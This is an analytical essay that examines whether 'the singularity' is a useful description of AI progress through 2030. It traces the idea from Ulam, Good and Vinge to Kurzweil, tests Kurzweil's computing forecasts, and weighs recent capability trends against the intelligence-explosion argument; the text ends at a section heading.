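# Is "the singularity" a useful description of AI change in the next few years?

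## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and statisticians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and the name became popular in the 1980s and 1990s. In the best-known version, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge by 2045.

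For decades, people used "the singularity" to describe a distant future. Some in the AI industry now apply it to the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world is already in the singularity. Whether the term is a good description of near-term AI change (from now to the end of 2030) depends on what it means, and the people who popularized it meant rather different things by it.

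### From a conversation to a forecast

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a 1958 obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these changes made people seem to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

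Ulam's account of the singularity is only that one sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines. It follows a remark in which von Neumann worried that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. The wording is Ulam's summary, not a transcript. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, but nobody can now tell whether either man had that meaning in mind. Later writers read more into the sentence. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) prints it as von Neumann's own words and concludes from it that human progress is exponential. Ulam reported only that progress was accelerating, which it can do without being exponential.

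The idea that machines would surpass humans had a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. According to the same timeline, the statistician I. J. Good described a particular mechanism for this in 1959. People cite his fuller account, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine and looks to theories of the brain for clues about how to build one.

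Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform society in an unimaginable way. His argument doesn't rely on a trend in computing power or on joining brains to computers. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes the passage at the head of a section but stops just before that condition.

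Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put Ulam's word and Good's mechanism together. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, and he gave the paper at a symposium with NASA sponsorship. He saw four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
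- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The last two routes involve people, and even the network route includes its users. Vinge called the human side of the list intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely much easier than AI alone, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Of the projects he suggested, he believed that using the Internet as a combined tool of people and machines was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity first. This is quite different from a lone computer redesigning itself.

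The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is also the end of the near term. He called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, which Vinge thought would, however fast, produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

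Vinge also added the idea of a limit to foresight, describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence came partly from his own trade, science fiction. Writers of technically careful stories had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead, but now found that when they extrapolated diligently, they reached something unknowable quite soon. This is weak evidence about the world because it concerns what novelists find hard to write. The reasoning behind the idea is stronger. If the agents who make the next discoveries are much cleverer than the forecaster, the forecaster can no longer guess what they will do in the usual ways.

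Kurzweil shifted his definition of the singularity from the pace of technological change to the merger of human and artificial intelligence into one integrated system. His 2005 book defined it as a future period when technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life is irreversibly different. The book already predicted the merger, but as the process that brings the singularity about and culminates in it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) describes a future nanotechnology that extends the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying its computing power by millions, and writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity".

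Kurzweil's timetable has three steps. By 2029, an AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation. In the 2030s, people connect the upper layers of the cortex to the cloud. By 2045, his date for the singularity, they have extended their minds many millions of times over. On a literal reading, only the first step falls in the next few years, and Kurzweil does not call that step the singularity. Anyone who says the singularity is happening in 2026 is either using the word in a different sense or dating it nearly two decades earlier than he does.

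### Four claims under one word

Between them, these texts make four separate claims, which don't fit together as a single story that grew more detailed over time.

The claim about accelerating trends is that technology, especially computing, improves at an ever faster pace. Kurzweil's version, the law of accelerating returns, is that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. The claim about self-improving machines comes from Good, who argued that an AI able to design AI would set off a rapid series of better designs. Many authors now write about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, but they disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. The third claim is that humans will merge with machines. The last is that prediction has a limit, because beyond some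 point people's present models of the world will stop working.

None of these implies another. Computing could get cheaper at an accelerating rate because companies spend more on it each year, while human engineers still do all the designing. A machine could start designing its successors after chips had stopped improving. Surgeons might join brains to computers over a century, with every step foreseen. Forecasts can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as a war.

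Definitions of the singularity differ on whether it involves people merging with machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "technological singularity" and "intelligence explosion" to mean the same thing, a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. Their definition doesn't include merger, which is central to Kurzweil's. Vinge lists close links between people and computers as one of four routes, so on his account the singularity could happen without implants.

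More recently, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) argues that current machine learning has limits built into its principles. A neural network that trains on a new task tends to lose what it learned from the old one, and nobody can read its inner workings well enough to modify them part by part. Erden nonetheless calls an AI-driven singularity a grounded prospect if AI designers learn from newer work in evolutionary biology. Whether or not Erden is right about these limits, it is coherent to consider a singularity a real prospect while doubting that extending current methods will lead to it.

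Kurzweil and Vinge disagree most sharply about prediction. Kurzweil says he uses the word as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend so radical a shift with our present intelligence. But he expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt as the shift happens, so the limit applies to people without enhancement and is temporary for everyone else. He still gives dates for developments along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained in 2007 that the various definitions of the singularity contradict one another more than they support one another. He observed that Kurzweil extends today's trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing or with Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the event.

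Although Vinge wrote that models must be discarded, he went on to describe the minds of the new era in some detail. They would communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. The "weak" kind is a human-like mind that runs much faster, and the "strong" kind differs from ours in more than speed. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might produce no human insight in a thousand years. The limit to prediction looks much more plausible for the strong kind, since one can guess roughly what a very fast human-like engineer will work on. People who took the idea seriously were already debating this in the 1990s. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects emails from a debate that included Vinge himself,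 and the first post is about whether people could understand posthumans at all.

All four claims also depend on the assumption that a great advance in capability soon changes how people live and work. The early authors hardly discuss this assumption. Good and Vinge go from describing the machine to describing a transformed society in a sentence or two.

### Three curves that people confuse

At least three kinds of growth can be described as "accelerating" for a while, but they have very different long-term outcomes. In the formulas below, x is the size of some quantity, such as computing power per dollar, and t is time in years. Each curve starts at x = 1.

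Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If the quantity doubles every year, then

x(t) = 2^t

and it stands at 32 after five years, 1,024 after ten and about a million after twenty. Growth is proportional to the amount already there. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days on a lake: seven doublings multiply them by 128, so pads that cover less than 1 percent of the water can fill the lake after only seven more. He also writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. A pure exponential has no such place. It doubles in one year at the start and in one year at the end, and the apparent bend moves if one redraws the graph with a different vertical scale. What does exist is a threshold in the world, a size at which people begin to notice or to care.

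S-shaped growth starts out like an exponential and then slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the formula is

x(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

In logistic growth, the rate is proportional both to the current amount and to the room left. After five years the quantity is 31, almost the same as under exponential growth. After ten it is 506, about half the exponential figure, and after twenty it has almost stopped growing, at 999. Kurzweil's lily pad parable shows how exponential growth can surprise people, but the pads also fit the logistic pattern, because they must stop spreading once they cover the lake.

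The remaining curve reaches infinity at a definite date. A simple case is

x(t) = 10 / (10 − t)

in which the quantity is ten divided by the number of years left until year ten. It grows in proportion to the square of its own size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At year ten the formula asks for a division by zero and gives no value. This is a finite-time singularity.

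| Year | Exponential | S-shaped, ceiling 1,000 | Infinite at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 489 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | no value |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | no value |

Only the last column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where the function has no value. An exponential has a finite value on every date. So does the faster "double" exponential that Kurzweil sees in some technologies, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, the first five yearly values of 2^(2^t) are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Kurzweil explains the mathematical meaning of the word with the function 1/x, which has the same shape as the last column, but he states that growth rates in his own forecast stay finite and only appear to break the continuity of history. The mathematical concept that gives his singularity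 its name therefore does not support the idea.

Real quantities do not become infinite, so when a finite-time curve fits some data, it is sensible to conclude that the process behind the data must change before the date in the formula, because something runs out or a new constraint takes hold. The fit does not show what happens then, and it is also a poor guide to how things look beforehand. In the example, the curve with the singularity trails the plain exponential for almost the whole decade and overtakes it less than four days before the end.

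The most practical way to tell the three curves apart is to track the doubling time. It stays constant on an exponential, shrinks on the way to a finite-time singularity, and lengthens on an S-curve, imperceptibly at first. The S-curve in the table takes just over a year to double the first time and about 1.6 years to go from 250 to 500, after which it never doubles again. The measurements have to run long enough to show the difference. At year five the exponential and the S-curve are only about 3% apart, well within the error of most measurements of technology, but their forecasts for year twenty differ by a factor of a thousand.

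### What a useful description has to do

A description can be vivid, and true in some loose sense, without helping anyone. It seems fair to ask four things of this one.

A useful description should name the right causes. If AI systems improve very quickly up to 2030 because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more researchers, "intelligence explosion" would describe the speed correctly but not the cause. That mistake would matter because progress that depends on growing budgets could slow when they stop growing. The stronger claim is that progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps speeding up because AI contributes to AI research, without continually increasing inputs from outside. Rapid progress alone does not show that this is happening.

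A useful description should also make predictions that someone can check. Vinge does this fairly well. Besides his window of dates, he listed symptoms to expect on the way, such as automation replacing higher and higher levels of work and ideas spreading ever faster. He also described what failure would look like: hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and machines would grow very powerful without anything ever waking up. Kurzweil's dates can be checked too, as can his prediction of a millionfold extension of the mind. But nobody can check his claim that growth will be so steep that it appears vertical, because that depends on who is looking and on what scale.

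The singularity, a steady exponential and an S-curve whose ceiling is still some way off all imply that AI will be much more capable in 2030 than in 2026. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy at the pace of earlier technologies might well agree. Such an improvement would therefore do little to show that "singularity" is the right description. Testing that requires evidence on points where these views differ, such as whether doubling times are shrinking and whether they would keep shrinking if spending stopped growing.

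Finally, the description should help people make decisions, such as when a government should bring in rules or what a student should train in. If present models fail beyond a certain point, we cannot use them to rank options beyond it, and can only give advice about what to do beforehand. Vinge accepted this. He wrote that people are still free to set the initial conditions, much as small things can trigger a large avalanche, but admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

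## Computing trends and the date 2045

Kurzweil calculates his date for the singularity by extending the falling cost of computing into the future, comparing the result with an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, and finding the year in which machines are far enough ahead. He expects the trend to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

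Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil described a broader trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), where he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's law covers only chips, the last of five technologies on that chart, which followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. His points curved upward on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

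*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, turns this into a small model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially. Kurzweil then assumes that N, the resources people devote to computing, also grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution is a double exponential.

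The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the growth rate of knowledge were proportional to the square root of computing power, perhaps because people find the easy ideas first, W would grow only as the square of time. Kurzweil does not consider weaker feedback like this. In the appendix he does consider feedback stronger than proportional, which gives a finite-time singularity, but he rejects that case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy.

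The second layer of growth in Kurzweil's model comes entirely from N, the computing budget. He explains, reasonably, that cheaper computing attracts more money, but his equations assume that the budget grows rather than deriving its growth from cheaper computing. If N stays constant, the model goes back to a plain exponential, so the acceleration in it is not self-sustaining.

### From calculations per dollar to 2029 and 2045

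Kurzweil measures brains and computers in calculations per second (cps). His 2001 estimate for the brain multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 cps. The 2005 book uses 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for one that simulates the important details of every neuron and connection. He estimates the whole human race at 10^26 cps, which is ten billion brains at the lower figure.

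In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) based his 2029 date for human-level AI on forecasts about hardware and software. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010 and $1,000 to buy the same capacity by 2020. For the software, he relied on reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, so he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to add the methods in those models to their AI tools and match human intelligence by the end of the decade.

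The date for the singularity uses hardware alone. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, reasons as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore add about 10^26 cps, equal to all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, so a year's spending will buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

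Kurzweil does not count the early 2030s as the singularity because, he writes, computing at that level does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of human intelligence. He chooses 2045 because he projects a billionfold margin by then, which he considers enough. That threshold is a judgment, and he gives no argument for it. The billion is the number of $1,000 lots in a trillion dollars. If he had asked when $1 million, rather than $1,000, would buy one human race's worth of computing, he would have got a millionfold margin and an earlier date.

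AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument, similarly finds no clear reason why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. It suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. This objection is stronger because Kurzweil himself says that machines equal to humanity in raw capacity would be more powerful than humanity, since they share skills, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. AI Impacts also notes that he counts only the computers built each year, although he wants to compare total capacity. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years. More seriously, he never compares the pace of software with the pace of hardware in years, so his argument doesn't show that the software will be ready in time.

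### How far the date moves

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps takes thirty doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year from 2032, the thirtieth doubling comes in 2062. To finish by 2045, it would have to double about every five months. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 cps per $1,000, by assuming specialized chips and spare capacity on the Internet. Starting there, the doubling time would still have to shorten to about eight months.

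The appendix contains a formula for this, which Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. With S for the cps that $1,000 buys,

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about fourteen months in 2005 to eight in 2045. Under the formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. The formula's figure for 2045 is only about a fortieth of the required 10^26, so the dates in the appendix and the main text differ by four years.

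The real trend has been slower. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000 in the eighteen years to 2023. He also describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upward. A straight line means a constant doubling time, and at sixteen months per doubling, computing would not reach the old threshold by 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical newsletter essay, finds that on Kurzweil's own data $1,000 bought about 10^14 cps in 2023, a hundredth of what he had forecast.

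*Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), found even slower growth. Among 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the type of chip most used for AI, speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. The paper measured speed at a fixed numerical precision, but newer AI chips gain much of their speed by working with shorter, less precise numbers. This may explain part of the difference from Kurzweil's figure.

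The table shows when $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains, for three estimates of one brain's capacity. Kurzweil now prefers the lowest, 10^14 cps. The last two rows start from 10^14 cps per $1,000 in 2023.

| Growth in computing per dollar | Brain = 10^14 cps | Brain = 10^16 cps | Brain = 10^19 cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 2044 | 2049 | 2055 |
| 10^16 cps in 2020, then doubling every year | 2047 | 2053 | 2063 |
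| Doubling every 16 months | 2067 | 2076 | 2089 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2106 | 2123 | 2148 |

Kurzweil has always said that even large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power move the date by only a few years. That is nearly right on his formula, where a 100,000-fold range in the estimate moves the date by eleven years, but only because the formula assumes rapid doubling. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same range moves the date by about four decades. The doubling time matters more than the brain estimate, and it has been longer than he expected.

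*Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT News, 2025) reports that Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date but now attaches it to a millionfold expansion of the mind. This is a much lower threshold than a billion times all human intelligence. If a brain needs 10^14 cps, a millionfold expansion takes 10^20 cps per person, which $1,000 would buy around 2050 at the sixteen-month doubling rate. A budget of $10,000 per person would bring the date forward to 2045. The hardware calculation can therefore still produce his date, but the result depends on the chosen multiple and budget.

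### Ceilings, milestones and the complexity of the brain

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth processes flatten into S-curves. He argues that if technological change follows an S-curve, it can grow only about a hundredfold more from the point Kurzweil calls the knee of the curve.

Kurzweil agrees that growth in any single technology levels off. His 2001 essay calls Moore's law an S-curve and predicts that it will end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, so a series of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth, and that the physical limits of computation are too far off to matter this century. The four such handovers on his chart give his argument some support but don't guarantee a fifth on schedule. He expected three-dimensional circuits,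 perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over by about 2020, but the chips that train AI in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits. Engineers have kept computing power per dollar rising by specializing those chips. The figures so far show neither Modis's ceiling nor Kurzweil's speed-up.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that the growth Kurzweil describes becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil says that people would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in the fourteen years after 2000, and then again in the next seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinite progress would occur before 2028. This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, whose stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule the intervals are roughly twelve and a half years, six and a half, and four and a half, which is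 ordinary exponential growth. A "year of progress" is harder to define than calculations per dollar, because nobody has a unit for progress in general.

The same problem affects Kurzweil's longest charts, which go back to the origin of life. They plot how long ago each major event in evolution and technology happened against the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that change has accelerated for billions of years. Critics reply that people choose the milestones in hindsight and know recent events in more detail than distant ones.

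This bias could produce the pattern. Suppose someone lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the points form a straight line whatever happened in history. Someone who chose events the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the pace of change seeming to explode in 1900. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from different sources, many of them gathered by Modis, and showing that they follow the same trend. This makes it unlikely that one person's taste explains the line, but it does not remove the bias, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date.

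Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection about software in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware isn't enough without a deep understanding of human cognition, which doesn't grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake," in which scientists need more specialized knowledge and have to revise their theories more as they go further in explaining a natural system. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

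Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which comes to about 50 million bytes after compression. The brain contains far more detail than that, but much of it repeats the same patterns, so engineers don't have to understand each connection separately. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but a short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to explain. The genome also works only inside a cell and a developing body.

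Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat deep understanding of cognition as a condition for rapid progress in AI. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, and developers built them without a complete model of the brain. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, since the whole-brain models that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s have not arrived. If AI does reach human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about how it would happen.

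Kurzweil also has a better reply to the objection that hardware is not software than he had in 2005. He has always accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", but his 2024 book adds a case in which cheap hardware made an old software idea work. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer neural network, told him that extra layers should overcome its failures, but Rosenblatt died before he could test this. Networks with many layers needed more computing and data than anyone could afford. Kurzweil calculates that computing power per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, by which time such networks had become practical. So hardware and software do not progress independently, and cheaper computing lets researchers find out which ideas work. His calculation cannot show how much software progress a given amount of hardware will bring.

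### Where the trends stand in late 2026

Measures of what AI systems can do have risen much faster than computing power per dollar. This is possible because developers have also bought far more chips and improved their training methods, and they now use AI for some of the development work.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous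 AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can do nearly all of the tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, so METR's figures can't show whether the doubling time has shrunk further in 2026. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for two working days, since METR's tasks have clear goals and a score, and half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail.

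The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one scale, so that harder tests can measure models that have mastered the easier ones. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year.

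Both measures show faster progress from about 2024. On Epoch's index, the rate then stayed about the same for two years, which resembles a single step up in speed. A finite-time singularity requires the speed to keep rising, as it also would under Kurzweil's double exponential. Two years is a short time in which to distinguish these patterns, though, and the difference between 14 and 16 points could reflect a slow increase.

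### Why the same progress looks explosive or steady

Kurzweil illustrated the effect of scale in his 2001 essay with two charts of the number of computers on the Internet. On a linear scale, the line is almost flat until the mid-1990s, then rises sharply. On a logarithmic scale, the same data rise steadily throughout. He points out that few people noticed when the Internet quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 machines over two years in the 1980s, but everyone noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later.

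METR's results follow the same pattern. The time horizon doubled about eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. The first doubling added three and a half minutes, and the last added eight hours. On a chart in hours, nearly all the progress seems to come at the end, but on a logarithmic chart every doubling has the same height.

Epoch's index is roughly a logarithmic scale. In the statistical model behind it, each extra point multiplies a system's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, so a constant yearly gain in points multiplies the odds by a constant factor each year. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the index gains 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about five points. A gain of 15 points a year may therefore describe much the same progress as an eightfold yearly increase in task length, even though the eightfold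 increase sounds more dramatic.

Scores on a single test form a third shape, an S-curve. Suppose the odds of success triple with each new generation of models. Starting from about 1%, the success rate rises to 4%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. People who follow only this test would see almost no progress, then a sudden jump, then a plateau, even though the odds improve by the same factor each time. They could report a breakthrough and then a slowdown, but both would come from expressing ability as a percentage.

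The right scale depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether a system can take over a two-day job needs the horizon in hours, and for that employer the last doubling matters more than the first. Someone who wants to know whether progress is accelerating needs the doubling time, or the change in the yearly gain on Epoch's index. The result still depends on the choice of tests, because a point on the index is defined by those tests and a statistical model. A real acceleration should appear on several independently built measures at once, as the one in 2024 did on METR's and Epoch's.

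## The argument that smarter machines will design smarter machines

METR's horizons and Epoch's index cannot yet show whether AI progress has begun to feed on itself. The main reason to expect that it will is Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, which breaks down into six steps:

1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
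2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
4. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can improve on itself in the same way, and so can each of its successors.
6. Machine intelligence will therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

In an earlier essay, Good (1962) briefly argued for the first step. He wrote that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

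The argument's problems start at step 5. If greater intelligence always makes a better designer, each machine will be better than the last, but the argument doesn't establish by how much. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, the next improves on the first by 5%, and each later gain is half the previous one. Even if the series never ended, no machine would be more than about 21% better than the original designers. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his steps are also consistent with improvement this limited.

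### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that its assumptions are easier to see. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

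- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise comes with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers deliberately keeps the timing loose. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still expect nothing remarkable by 2030.

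Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers doubt that such a system would understand anything or be conscious, but Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behavior alone, since a system that behaves superintelligently will transform the world either way.

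The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Emulating a brain more and more accurately only gives the same brain, so that method wouldn't lead directly to AI+. Machine learning could, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since the strongest systems of 2026 come from machine learning, the premise looks fairly safe, provided the method reaches human level.

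The argument depends mainly on its third premise, and Chalmers says that premise's most crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design. This rules out the shrinking series above. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on this thesis.

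The mathematics is short. Let G measure some ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. Suppose that people can build a machine with more G than they have themselves, and call the ratio between the two δ. If G′ always rises at least in proportion to G, every later generation can also improve on its designer by at least the factor δ. After n generations,

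G(n) ≥ δⁿ × G(0)

where G(0) is the human level. With δ = 1.1, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. The thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible machine or forever. It only has to hold for one type of machine and for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

The formula describes growth per generation rather than per year. If every generation takes equally long, growth is only exponential, and it can be slow. At two generations a year, there would be about eight before the end of 2030. Gains of 10% per generation would then slightly more than double the starting level, and a hundredfold increase would require gains of about 78% per generation.

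Chalmers gets a more dramatic result by adding a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If a machine needs two years to design a successor that thinks twice as fast, the successor needs only one year for the same work, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years (a finite-time singularity). He accepts that physics forbids this, and that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. His argument applies to the next few years only if the generations get shorter or the gains are large.

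His direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. David Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about whether high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

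Chalmers could answer the second point by letting G stand for design ability instead of intelligence. But Thorstad notes that the example would then have to show that Turing's machines were good designers, which is far from obvious, and that Turing was only slightly better at design than other people, which seems wrong.

### Which objections would stop an explosion

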